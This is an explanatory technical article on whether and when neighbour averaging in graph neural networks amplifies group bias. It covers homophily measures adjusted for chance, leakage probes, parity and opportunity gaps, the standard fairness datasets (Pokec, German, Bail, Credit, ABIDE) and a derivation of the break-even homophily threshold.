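# How Graph Structure and Neighbour Averaging Amplify Group Bias in Graph Neural Networks

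## Background: message passing, homophily and group fairness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships or proteins and their interactions. It computes a list of numbers for each member of the network, partly from the lists of that member's neighbours. Current uses include credit scoring, recidivism prediction and recommendation (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026, *FairProp*). Where members of one social group tend to connect with each other, using neighbours' lists can make a member's numbers reflect group membership, and predictions may then differ by group.

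Suppose a bank uses such a model on a social network to score loan applicants. Its data exclude gender but include income, which in this network is somewhat higher for men. One applicant's income is a poor clue to gender, because many women earn more than many men. But the model also averages the incomes of the applicant's fifty friends, and if forty of them share the applicant's gender, that average can be a much better clue than any single income. The bank can therefore end up approving men and women at different rates, even without gender in its data.

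*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls this structural bias propagation. It does not always happen. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) cite some studies in which graph structure amplifies bias and another in which it reduces it, and they consider these findings not yet reconciled.

### One layer of a graph convolutional network

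A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. Each node has features, which are the recorded facts about it (e.g. income, length of employment), and a label, which is the outcome to predict (e.g. repaid or not). Labels are known for only some nodes, and the model predicts the rest. A node's representation is the list of numbers that stands for it at a given stage of the computation. At the start, these numbers are its features.

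Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, describe the scheme that most GNNs share. The network forms a message for each pair of neighbours, aggregates the messages that arrive at a node, and combines the result with the node's previous representation. The name for this is message passing. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. For node *i*, one layer of it computes

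$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the representation of node *j* going into the layer, and $N(i)$ is the set of *i*'s neighbours. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, which are the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ is simple and non-linear, and often replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum matters most for fairness. It mixes the neighbours' representations with the node's own in proportions $\alpha_{ij}$.

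Each node counts as one of its own neighbours. Kipf and Welling add this self-connection to the graph before normalising, because adding the node's own features afterwards can make values explode or vanish over many layers. After two layers, a node's representation draws on nodes up to two edges away, and after three layers, on nodes up to three edges away.

The proportions are usually set in one of two ways. Row normalisation sets $\alpha_{ij} = 1/(d_i+1)$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, which gives a plain average. Symmetric normalisation, which Kipf and Welling use, sets $\alpha_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, so the weight also depends on the neighbour's degree, $d_j$. Suppose an applicant has three friends: one with three friends, one whose only friend is the applicant, and one with 99 friends. Under row normalisation, the applicant and each friend get a weight of 0.25. Under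 symmetric normalisation, the applicant and the first friend still get 0.25, but the second gets 0.35 and the third 0.05. These weights add up to 0.90, so the result is not strictly an average.

The difference is easy to overlook when reading proofs about bias. In *BeMap*, for instance, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) prove their results for row normalisation and leave out $\sigma$. They defend omitting $\sigma$ with a test on one dataset, where the network classified about as accurately without it.

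### The same model without the graph

Without the sum over neighbours, the formula becomes $\sigma(h_i W)$, a layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses only a node's own features. Kipf and Welling tested this change on three citation networks, where the nodes are documents and the edges are citations, using only 20 labelled documents per class for training. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 55.1% on Cora, from 70.3% to 46.5% on Citeseer and from 79.0% to 71.4% on Pubmed.

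Comparing the same pair of models can also isolate what the graph contributes to bias. Lin and colleagues compare a two-layer MLP with a two-layer GCN of the same width and with the same $\sigma$, so aggregation is the only difference. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) instead tunes each model's settings separately. This is reasonable for seeing each model at its best, but a difference between the MLP and the GCN may then be partly due to tuning.

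### Homophily, and how much of it is chance

Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to connect. In social networks it has many causes, from schools to shared workplaces. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) define two homophily coefficients in *FMP*. Label homophily is the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. Sensitive homophily is the fraction that join two nodes with the same sensitive attribute, meaning the group membership (gender, race, age, region) used to judge fairness. They found that 95% of edges join members of the same group in two samples of the Slovak social network Pokec, compared with 72% in a network of NBA basketball players.

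A raw share like this means little without the group sizes. If 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to the other, and friendships form at random, both ends of a friendship fall in the large group with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and in the small group with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So 82% of friendships join people of the same group with no preference at work at all. With two equal groups the chance level is 50%. For this reason Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, reject the raw share as a way to compare datasets. They recommend subtracting the chance level and rescaling:

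$$h_{adj} = \frac{h - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}$$

where $h$ is the raw share and $\bar p_k$ is the proportion of all edge ends that belong to group *k*. The result is 1 when every edge stays within a group and close to 0 when edges ignore the groups. If everyone has the same number of friends, a raw share of 0.85 becomes 0.17 in the 90/10 network and 0.70 in the 50/50 one.

Homophily measures can give different values for the same network when people differ in their number of ties. Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026), in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks*, consider a population with a 20% minority in which a same-group tie is four times as likely as a cross-group tie. In their model, this is a preference of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Members of the majority then have more ties. A measure with a chance level based on group sizes alone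 counts those extra ties as segregation and gives 0.67. The Coleman index, an older measure from sociology, keeps each person's number of ties, draws the partners at random from the population, and recovers 0.60. Platonov and colleagues' formula assumes that well-connected people are also more likely to be drawn as partners, and gives 0.44. With two equal groups, all three give 0.60.

This probably explains a disagreement in the literature. Platonov and colleagues say their measure, known in network science as the assortativity coefficient, is comparable across datasets. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a review of such measures, calls the same coefficient severely biased by unequal group sizes. Both are partly right, because random wiring gives a score near zero whatever the group sizes, but the same preference gives a lower score when the groups are unequal. One proposed fix is to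 divide by group sizes, but *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) proves that the measure then loses other useful properties, such as a fixed value for a perfectly homophilous graph.

Label homophily and sensitive homophily can differ widely in the same graph. The shares below are sums of the edge-type proportions that Qian and colleagues publish for three datasets common in the fairness literature. The chance levels are calculated from group sizes alone.

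| Dataset | Same-group edges | By chance | Same-label edges | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (gender; credit risk) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Bail (race; bail decision) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Credit (age; default) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

In German, edges tend to connect people of the same gender but are almost unrelated to credit risk. Averaging over neighbours therefore keeps the genders apart while mixing good and bad risks about as much as random edges would. Bail shows the reverse pattern, with edges that follow the label and are almost unrelated to the sensitive group. Credit has the highest raw share of same-group edges of the three, mostly because one age group makes up 91% of the people.

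These measures all describe a whole graph. Local homophily is the share of a single node's edges that connect it to nodes with the same label or group, and it can differ widely from the overall figure. In an example from Platonov and colleagues, four red nodes all connect to each other, and each also connects to three blue nodes that have no other connections. One third of the edges join nodes of the same colour, but local homophily is one half for each red node and zero for each blue node.

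### Leakage

Leakage is how well someone could recover group membership from a representation. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the group from the finished representations. Lin and colleagues train a model on its ordinary task, freeze its first layer, and fit a logistic regression to that layer's output.

A probe's accuracy, like homophily, has to be compared with a chance level. If 60% of users come from one region, a probe that always guesses that region is right 60% of the time without recovering any information about region, while a probe that reaches 85% has recovered a good deal. On Pokec-z, Lin and colleagues' probe of the MLP did assign every node to the majority group.

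Other measures avoid the problem. *FairSIN* (2024) uses conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the group that remains once the representation is known. For two groups of equal size, it is 1 bit when the representation reveals nothing about the group and 0.47 bits when the representation always allows 90% confidence. Jiang and colleagues use an upper bound on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the group. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) computes the correlation between each feature and the sensitive attribute. It uses "leakage" only for a rise in that correlation during message passing, a narrower sense than the one here. Correlation is quick to compute, but it misses group information that only a combination of features would reveal.

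### Gaps in the predictions

Leakage concerns what a representation contains. The applicant cares about the decision. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_g = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = g)$$

Here $r_g$ is the rate in group $g$, $\hat y$ is the prediction for a person and $s$ is that person's group. If the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the parity gap is 15 percentage points. The opportunity gap, $\Delta_{EO}$, is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, which here means those who would repay. Suppose 50 of the 100 men would repay and the bank approves 45 of them (90%), while 40 of the 100 women would repay and the bank approves 32 of them (80%). The opportunity gap is then 10 percentage points.

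A model can eliminate one gap without eliminating the other. In the German dataset, 499 of 690 men (72.3%) and 201 of 310 women (64.8%) are good credit risks. A classifier that got every client right would have an opportunity gap of zero but a parity gap of 7.5 points. Whether that parity gap is unfair depends on how the labels were produced, which neither formula takes into account.

Both formulas take an absolute value, so a published gap does not show which group fares worse, and a model that reverses an advantage can have the same gap as one that preserves it. For more than two groups, Kariotakis and Konar take the largest difference between any pair. For recommended links, they use the dyadic parity gap, which is the difference between the average predicted probabilities of same-group and cross-group links. If a model gives same-gender pairs an average probability of 0.30 and mixed pairs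 0.18, this gap is 0.12.

### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is an increase in leakage or in a gap, so it has to be measured against a baseline, and the literature uses several. Jiang and colleagues use the input features as the baseline and compare the group information in the features before and after aggregation. Lin and colleagues use an MLP, which does not use the graph. A third option is to use the true labels and check whether the predictions differ between groups by more than the labels do.

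A claim that a GNN "amplifies bias" is incomplete without a stated reference, because the choice of reference can change the conclusion. On Bail, Qian and colleagues measured a parity gap of 0.76 points for the MLP and 7.43 for the GCN, nearly a tenfold increase. But their group counts show that the true labels also differ by 7.5 points between the two racial groups. Compared with the labels, the GCN has not amplified the gap, and the MLP departs from the data by nearly equalising the rates. This comparison is approximate because the label gap covers all 18,876 defendants, while the model gaps cover only a test portion.

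### The recurring datasets

Most of the measurements in this field come from six graphs. Agarwal and colleagues built three of them, German, Credit and Bail (also called Recidivism), from tables by connecting people with similar records. Edges in these three graphs therefore represent similarity rather than actual relationships.

Studies that use Pokec measure fairness by different attributes. Qian and colleagues use region, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) uses gender, and *FairGE* (2026) runs both as separate variants. Results for the two attributes are not comparable, since friendships may divide sharply by region but hardly at all by gender. The table follows Qian and colleagues in using region.

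| Dataset | Nodes | An edge joins | Sensitive attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | friends | region | working field |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | friends | region | working field |
| NBA | 403 players | players linked on Twitter | nationality | salary |
| German | 1,000 bank clients | clients with similar credit accounts | gender | good or bad credit risk |
| Bail (Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants | defendants with similar records and demographics | race | bail or no bail |
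| Credit | 30,000 card holders | people with similar spending and payments | age (split at 25) | default or no default |

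## Where same-group edges come from in social, medical and biological graphs

The Pokec and German graphs both have a high share of same-group edges. Pokec's edges are friendships between users, so its share depends on whom people meet and like. Researchers made German's edges using a rule for which bank clients to connect, and another rule could have given a different share for the same clients.

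### Social networks: preference or opportunity

In *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks* (2024), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the unfairness of GNNs on social networks to homophily. They quote "similarity breeds connection" from the sociologists McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), and cite a finding that social media users connect more often within their own age group.

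This pattern can come from preference, where people choose similar friends from among those they meet, or from opportunity, where they mostly meet similar people to begin with. At a school where 90% of pupils are girls, a pupil's friends will probably be mostly girls even if gender plays no part in the choice, so the share of same-group edges does not distinguish preference from opportunity.

Jiang and colleagues found that 95.30% of friendships in Pokec-n and 95.06% in Pokec-z link users from the same region. If friendships were random, group sizes alone would produce shares this high only if about 97% of users came from one region. Geography probably explains much of the pattern, because most people meet mainly those who live nearby. The shares are therefore weak evidence that users prefer friends from their own region. Each sample also covers only part of Slovakia and omits friendships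 that cross its boundary, so the shares may not hold for Pokec as a whole.

The 72.37% share of same-group edges in the NBA graph, where the groups are American and foreign players, needs less explanation. If 83% of the players were American, random ties would produce a 72% share.

Separating preference from opportunity requires some record of who could have met whom. Sport, a newer graph from Qian and colleagues, comes close to having one. Its nodes are 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, and an edge means one follows the other on Twitter. The sensitive attribute is race (black or white), and the label is the player's sport. The two groups are almost equal in size, so about 50% of random edges would join players of the same race. In the actual graph 83% do, which looks like a strong racial preference.

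However, more than 90% of the white players play baseball, more than 90% of the black players play basketball, and 95% of edges connect players in the same sport. The published counts let us check how much of the 83% this explains. The last column below gives the share expected if players chose whom to follow at random within each pool and were all equally active.

| Edges | Same race | Expected with no racial preference |
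|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 50% |
| Within one sport | 86% | 86–87% |
| Between the two sports | 22% | 13% |

Within each sport, players follow others of their own race about as often as they would by chance. Edges between the sports show some sign of same-race preference, but they make up only 5% of the total. Nearly all of the racial homophily in this graph therefore comes from basketball and baseball players mostly following others in their own sport.

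The same calculation is less conclusive for Occupation, a graph of Twitter users in psychology and computer science with gender as the sensitive attribute. Here 62% of edges join users of the same gender, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among edges within a field, the share is also 62%, but the share expected by chance is between 53% and 63%, depending on how the edges divide between the two fields. Segregation by field could therefore explain anywhere from some to nearly all of the homophily. The sampling may also matter, because Qian and colleagues started from random users and added followers for up to six layers, recruiting people through the same ties that the graph records.

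Zhang and colleagues call a graph highly homophilous when at least half of its edges connect nodes in the same group, and they expect every social network to meet this threshold. If there are two groups, of any size, a graph with random edges meets it too.

A GNN averages over an edge in the same way whether preference or opportunity produced it, but the cause matters when deciding what to do about the edge. In the Sport graph, most same-race edges also join players of the same sport, which is what the model has to predict. Removing edges because they join players of the same race would therefore remove much of the information that makes the graph useful for predicting sport.

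Zhang and colleagues assume that group membership influences both a person's features and their ties. A user's region, for instance, can affect both their job and who their friends are. In a constructed graph, a researcher instead starts with a table of features and computes the edges from it.

### Graphs built from similar records

German, Bail and Credit connect people with similar records, who need not know each other. Such a rule can separate groups even if it never uses group membership. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and several yes-or-no features, such as owning a home. Each feature is true of 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the features are independent within each group. The rule connects two people if all their features match. On a single feature, two members of the same group match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two people from different groups match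 with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With *k* features, the share of same-group edges is

$$\frac{0.58^k}{0.58^k + 0.42^k}$$

If the features are independent, two people who agree on one feature have a 58% chance of belonging to the same group. The chance is 66% if they agree on two features, 83% for five and 96% for ten. Agreement on many features is therefore strong evidence of a shared group, even though each feature is weak evidence by itself. Real features are not independent, so the chance would usually rise more slowly.

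The effect varies a lot in practice. Adjusted homophily, a measure from Platonov and colleagues, is about 0.52 for gender in German, 0.56 for age in Credit and 0.04 for race in Bail when calculated from the edge proportions published by Qian and colleagues. The Bail result is surprising because only its rule explicitly includes demographic characteristics. Perhaps the other features vary too little by race and outweigh the demographic ones in the similarity score. The list of inputs to the rule is a poor guide to how homophilous a graph is, so a designer who wants to know has to measure it.

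Edges of this kind are also largely redundant. Qian and colleagues point out that the similarities are already in the features, so the graph repeats information that an MLP has, and may add noise. They use this to explain why the MLP's accuracy is competitive on these three datasets. A friendship in Pokec, by contrast, can provide information that neither friend's profile contains.

Qian and colleagues also show how easily a designer can change the homophily of such a graph. They wanted a version of Bail in which the edges help prediction, so they removed 40,000 edges between black and white defendants with the same outcome and added tens of thousands between defendants who share both race and outcome. By their edge counts, the share of same-race edges rose from 52% to 65%, although no defendant's record changed. Bias measured on a constructed graph therefore depends partly on how the graph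 was built.

### Patient graphs with demographic edges

In some medical graphs, the designer uses group membership as a criterion for connecting nodes. Each node is a patient or a scan, its features come from brain images, and its edges depend on other facts about the patient, such as sex or age. Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Spectral Graph Convolutions for Population-based Disease Prediction* and evaluated it at greater length in *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018).

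They used two databases. ABIDE contains brain scans from 20 sites, and the task is to tell 403 people with autism from 468 without it. ADNI contains repeated scans of older people, and the task is to predict which of 540 people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. The weight of the edge between scans *v* and *w* is

$$W(v,w) = \mathrm{Sim}(v,w)\,\sum_{h} \gamma_h(v,w)$$

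where $\gamma_h$ is 1 if the two people match on attribute *h* and 0 if they do not. For sex and scanning site a match means the same value, and for age it means a difference of less than two years. In ABIDE, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar the two people's patterns of brain connectivity are.

Suppose two people have a similarity of 0.5 and the graph uses sex and site. Their edge has weight 1 if they share both and 0.5 if they share only one. If they share neither, there is no edge, so a man and a woman scanned at different sites are never neighbours, however similar their brains are.

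Parisot and colleagues chose these attributes for medical reasons, looking for ones that help explain similarities between scans or between diagnoses. Women receive an autism diagnosis less often than men, and brain volumes vary with sex and age. Scanners and protocols differ by site, so images from the same site are easier to compare. They therefore chose sex because it is related to both the features and the label, but predictions can also easily differ by such an attribute.

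Demographic edges improved accuracy modestly. On ABIDE, the best graph model classified 70.4% of people correctly, compared with 65.3% for a linear classifier without a graph. A graph based only on scan similarity reached 68.3%, so sex and site added about two points. On ADNI, the best model reached 80.0%, compared with 70.4% for an MLP, but its graph also linked repeated scans of the same person, and those links alone added about ten points. Edges based on age lowered accuracy on both databases. These overall figures do not show whether the models worked equally well for men and women.

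*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that edges drawn from demographic similarity "can entrench demographic structure in the predictions". This is plausible, but the survey does not present it as a measured result. Ribeiro, Shumovskaia and colleagues (2022) tested this on ABIDE in *How fair is your graph?*, and their results suggest the opposite.

They compared four graphs: one based on sex, one on site, one on both, and a complete graph that connects everyone regardless of sex or site. Their published participant counts for the eight largest sites, where 83% of participants are men, show how much the graphs differ in homophily. The shares below are calculated as if all pairs of brains were equally similar.

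| Edges depend on | Same-sex share of total edge weight |
|---|---|
| nothing (complete graph) | 72% |
| site | 71% |
| sex and site | 95% |
| sex | 100% |

The sex-based graph had the smallest opportunity gap of all the models, so same-sex edges do not always increase bias. The opportunity gap here is the difference between men and women in the proportion of people with autism that the model detected. For the sex-based graph, it averaged 6.9 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on how Ribeiro and colleagues selected the training data. The complete graph and a linear classifier with no graph both had significantly larger gaps. The improvement did not reduce accuracy. In a second experiment, every graph model ranked people with autism above people without it more reliably, on average, than the linear classifier did.

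Ribeiro and colleagues' suggested explanation is that autism is associated with different patterns of brain connectivity in women and men. A graph based only on sex splits into two separate parts, one for each sex, so the model can represent the two patterns differently. The type of network probably helps, because it is a relative of the GCN that can subtract the neighbours' average as well as add it. The model can therefore compare a woman's scan with those of other women in the sex-based graph, whereas in the complete graph the average comes mostly from men.

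These results may not generalise. In the first experiment, all 100 models of each kind were tested on the same participants, so the statistical significance applies to retraining the models, not to testing new patients. The test set contained at most 20 women with autism, one per site, so a single woman could change the gap by five points or more. In the second experiment, which used ten different test sets, graphs with demographic or site information again had smaller gaps than the complete graph, but the database still contained few women. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not measure leakage. A graph that separates the sexes completely could well make sex easier to recover from the representations while making errors more equal.

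They also tried to reduce the gap by further training. They took a model with the complete graph and continued training it on women only, which narrowed the gap but made the ranking of patients less reliable for both sexes. A method that gives more weight to people the model first misclassified slightly improved the detection of autism in women. Neither method helped as clearly as changing the graph.

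This appears to be the only published measurement of group fairness on a patient graph that varies the demographic edges. Naeem's newer *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (2026) uses a patient's sex and age to set the edge weights of a graph, but the graph's nodes are the 12 leads of one patient's electrocardiogram. No edge connects two patients, so group information cannot spread between them.

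### Protein networks

In a protein interaction network, each node is a protein and each edge links two proteins that interact, for example by binding to each other. Biologists use GNNs on these networks to predict what a protein does or whether it plays a part in a disease. Fairness applies to people rather than proteins, so it is not obvious what a sensitive group would be here. At least three kinds of group could qualify, and they raise different problems.

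The simplest case is a protein network that covers several species, where nearly all recorded interactions join proteins of the same species because most experiments look for interactions within one organism. Homophily by species is therefore almost complete, but it mostly reflects biology. It becomes a problem only if a model predicts poorly for a species that matters to someone, such as a neglected parasite.

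Proteins don't have an ancestry group, so a protein network has no same-ancestry edges to count. Ancestry can still affect the network through the data, for example when researchers link genes to diseases using samples taken mostly from people of European descent. Any resulting bias lies in which links researchers could detect, and it affects patients from other populations who later rely on the predictions.

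The division between well-studied and little-studied proteins most resembles the groups in a social network, because every protein can belong to one or the other. Laboratories test popular proteins more often, so more of their interactions are recorded. This need not create homophily. Suppose that a fifth of proteins are well studied and that true interactions ignore this division. Suppose also that laboratories have found half of the interactions between two well-studied proteins, a tenth of those between a well-studied and a little-studied one, and a fiftieth of those between two little-studied ones. A well-studied protein then has five times as many recorded partners as a little-studied one, so the number of partners indicates a protein's group. The mix of partners does not, because 56% of them are well studied in both groups.

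Real laboratories may instead test proteins from a popular pathway mainly against each other, which would produce homophily as well as a difference in degree. Nobody seems to have established which of these patterns is stronger. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how group information spreads through a GNN on a protein network either, for any of the three kinds of group. A fairly easy first step would be to count the publications on each protein, divide the proteins into well-studied and little-studied, and compute the adjusted homophily of the network.

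## How one round of neighbour averaging changes what a node reveals about its group

However the edges arose, averaging over neighbours smooths out individual differences, which makes a difference between groups easier to see. It also blends the groups wherever edges cross between them, which makes that difference smaller. Leakage rises if the first effect is stronger and falls if the second is. For two groups of equal size, a short formula describes this balance.

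### Two equal groups

Suppose half of the bank's loan applicants are men and half are women, and the only feature is income, measured relative to the overall average. Men's incomes average $+m$ and women's average $-m$. Within each gender, incomes have a standard deviation of $s$, which we call the noise. Each applicant has $d$ friends, and a share $h$ of them are the same gender as the applicant. Once gender is accounted for, friends' incomes are unrelated.

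A man's average covers his own income and those of $dh$ men and $d(1-h)$ women. Its expected value is

$$\frac{m + dh\,m - d(1-h)\,m}{d+1} = m\cdot\frac{1+d(2h-1)}{d+1}$$

A woman's is the same with a minus sign. Averaging therefore multiplies the distance between the group means by $[1+d(2h-1)]/(d+1)$. It also divides the noise by $\sqrt{d+1}$, because an average of $d+1$ unrelated incomes varies less than a single income does. How easily someone can tell the groups apart depends on the distance between the means relative to the noise, and this ratio changes by the factor

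$$R = \frac{1+d(2h-1)}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

If incomes follow a normal distribution, the best guess of gender from a single income is right with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After averaging, the probability becomes $\Phi(|R|\,m/s)$. Both results assume every applicant has exactly the expected mix of friends, a simplification that matters in some graphs.

If $m/s = 0.25$, the gap between men's and women's average incomes is half a standard deviation, and the best guess of a person's gender from their income alone is right 60% of the time. If everyone has 15 friends, averaging cuts the noise to a quarter of its original size, and the accuracy of the new guess then depends on $h$.

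| Same-gender share of friends (*h*) | Distance between group means is multiplied by | R | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.6 | 82% |
| 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 0.10 | −0.69 | −2.75 | 75% |

If a friend has a 0.95 chance of sharing the applicant's gender, averaging hardly narrows the gap between the two genders' mean incomes but cuts the noise by three quarters, so income goes from a weak clue to gender to a fairly strong one. At 0.60, the gap shrinks as much as the noise does, and gender is as easy to guess as before. At 0.50, a friend's gender is unrelated to the applicant's, so the friends' incomes only dilute the applicant's own and make gender harder to guess.

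Strong cross-group linking also leaks gender. In the last row, 90% of friends have the other gender, as could happen on a dating site, so a man's average consists mostly of women's incomes. Men's averages are then lower than women's, but a probe can still predict gender by learning that the order is reversed.

The same $R$ applies when there are more features. With ten unrelated features, each as informative as income, the best guess of a node's group is right 79% of the time before averaging and more than 99% of the time afterwards at $h = 0.95$. The learned weights of a GCN layer cannot add to this information, but they can discard parts of it that do not help with the task, so a trained model may leak less than $R$ implies.

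### The break-even point

Leakage rises when $R$ is above 1 or below −1. Solving for $h$ gives an upper threshold of

$$h = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2(\sqrt{d+1}+1)}$$

and a lower one of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2(\sqrt{d+1}-1)}$. Between the two, averaging hides group membership. With 3 friends, this range runs from 0 to 0.67, so only fairly strong homophily increases leakage. With 15 friends it runs from 0.33 to 0.60, and with 99 friends from 0.44 to 0.55. Someone with many neighbours therefore needs only a slight imbalance among them for the average to give away their group.

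These thresholds assume groups of equal size. The formula also works for two unequal groups if everyone has the same number of neighbours and adjusted homophily, the measure that subtracts the chance level, replaces $2h-1$. Suppose again that everyone has 15 friends and 85% of friendships are within a group. In a 50/50 network, adjusted homophily is 0.70 and $R$ is 2.9. In a 90/10 network, adjusted homophily is 0.17 and $R$ is 0.9, so averaging slightly reduces leakage.

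### Jiang and colleagues' condition

Jiang and colleagues reach the same break-even point by a more general route. They consider a random graph with a given number of nodes, density (the share of possible edges that exist), same-group share of edges and split between two groups. Within each group the features follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance in both groups. Mutual information has no simple formula in this case, which is why they measure leakage by an upper bound on it. For two equal groups and one feature, the bound in bits is

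$$1-\log_2\!\left(1+e^{-2(m/s)^2}\right)$$

In the loan example with $h = 0.95$, the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.74 bits, while the mutual information, calculated numerically, rises from about 0.04 to 0.42 bits. The bound is therefore loose, and in general a rise in an upper bound does not prove a rise in the quantity it bounds. With equal groups, however, the two rise and fall together because both depend only on how separable the groups are.

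Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for aggregation to raise the bound:

$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2\,\min\{\zeta_1,\zeta_2\} > 1$$

$\nu_1$ is the weight on group 1 in the average for a node in group 1, and $\nu_2$ is the weight on group 1 in the average for a node in group 2. $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the numbers of nodes in those averages, counting the node itself. These definitions follow the proof in the appendix because the formulas for these quantities in the main text contain errors. With equal groups, $\nu_1-\nu_2$ is $[1+d(2h-1)]/(d+1)$ and both $\zeta$s are $d+1$, so the condition becomes $R^2 > 1$ and is also necessary.

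Jiang and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently high sensitive homophily increases bias, but low homophily can also meet their condition, because it squares the difference between the weights. With 15 neighbours and $h = 0.1$, the left-hand side of the condition is 7.6, well above the threshold.

Jiang and colleagues also find that bias grows more readily in larger graphs, in denser graphs and in graphs with more balanced groups. The first two findings both concern how many neighbours each person has. They hold density fixed as the graph grows, so a network with twice as many people gives each person about twice as many friends. In real networks, people in larger graphs don't necessarily have more neighbours. By the counts in *FairSIN*, people in Pokec-z have 19 neighbours each on average, while those in Bail, a much smaller graph, have 34. A network that grows is no closer to the threshold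 if its members have no more friends than before.

The finding about balance also depends on what we hold fixed, here the raw share of same-group edges. If we instead fix adjusted homophily and the number of neighbours, $R$ is the same for any split.

Their proof includes another source of leakage that their condition leaves out. If members of one group have more neighbours than members of the other, their averages vary less, and this difference in spread helps reveal which group a node belongs to. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of income, so that income reveals nothing about gender, but men have 15 friends and women have 3. After averaging, women's values are spread twice as widely as men's. Guessing "woman" for extreme values and "man" for values near the middle is right 66% of the time. A linear probe such as logistic regression would miss this difference because the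 group means are equal.

The theorems appear in a 2022 preprint. In the later conference version, *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) keep the symbol for sensitive homophily but leave both theorems out of the main text. They still write that neighbour aggregation amplifies bias relative to an MLP, but they omit the condition on homophily. Readers who know only that version could easily conclude that aggregation always amplifies bias.

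### Uneven neighbourhoods and similar friends

The counts in *FairSIN* make it possible to estimate $R$ for three of the standard graphs.

| Graph | Average neighbours | Of these, from the other group | R, if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z (region) | 19.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Pokec-n (region) | 16.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Bail (race) | 34.0 | 15.8 | 0.6 |

The Pokec estimates depend little on the assumption of equal groups. An 80/20 split would lower the Pokec-z figure only to about 3.9. One round of averaging should therefore make region much easier to recover in both Pokec samples and race somewhat harder to recover in Bail. But lower leakage does not guarantee more equal predictions, and on Bail the GCN had a much larger parity gap than the MLP.

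These estimates describe an average node, but individual nodes can differ a lot from it. In Pokec-z, 42,783 users (63%) have no neighbours from the other region. If everyone had 19 friends and cross-region friendships were spread at random, only about 40% of users would have none. Part of the difference arises because some users have few friends, but cross-region friendships may also be concentrated among certain people. For a user whose neighbours all come from the same region, the distance between the means does not shrink, and $R$ is $\sqrt{d+1}$.

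Averaging can also make a node's group harder to identify. In the loan example, a man might have 15 friends, only 3 of whom are men. If the network as a whole is homophilous, a probe learns to classify nodes with high averages as men. This man's average resembles a woman's, so the probe identifies him correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 60% before averaging.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues on Pokec-z fits this account. For users whose neighbours came mostly from the minority region, their probe of the GCN was much more accurate than their probe of the MLP, which assigned everyone to the majority region. They conclude that the GCN's representations carry a lot of group information for users who share a region with their neighbours. Aggregation probably explains the gap in accuracy, because it was the only difference between the two models.

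Uneven neighbourhoods also add noise that the formula for $R$ leaves out. If each friend independently has the applicant's gender with probability $h$, some people have more same-gender friends than expected and some have fewer. This multiplies the variance of the averages by

$$1 + 4h(1-h)\,\frac{d}{d+1}\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^2$$

With $m/s = 0.25$ and 15 friends, the standard deviation rises by at most 3%, so the results in the first table hardly change. The correction matters when the features are already a good clue. With $m/s = 2$, the best guess from one person's features is right 97.7% of the time. At $h = 0.72$, $R$ is 1.9, which predicts almost perfect accuracy after averaging. The actual accuracy falls slightly, to 96.7%, because a few people have friends mostly from the other group. Jiang and colleagues' proof leaves out the same variation, so their condition can hold here even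 though leakage falls. Amplification is therefore mainly a risk for weak clues, which a designer who removed gender from the data may have judged harmless.

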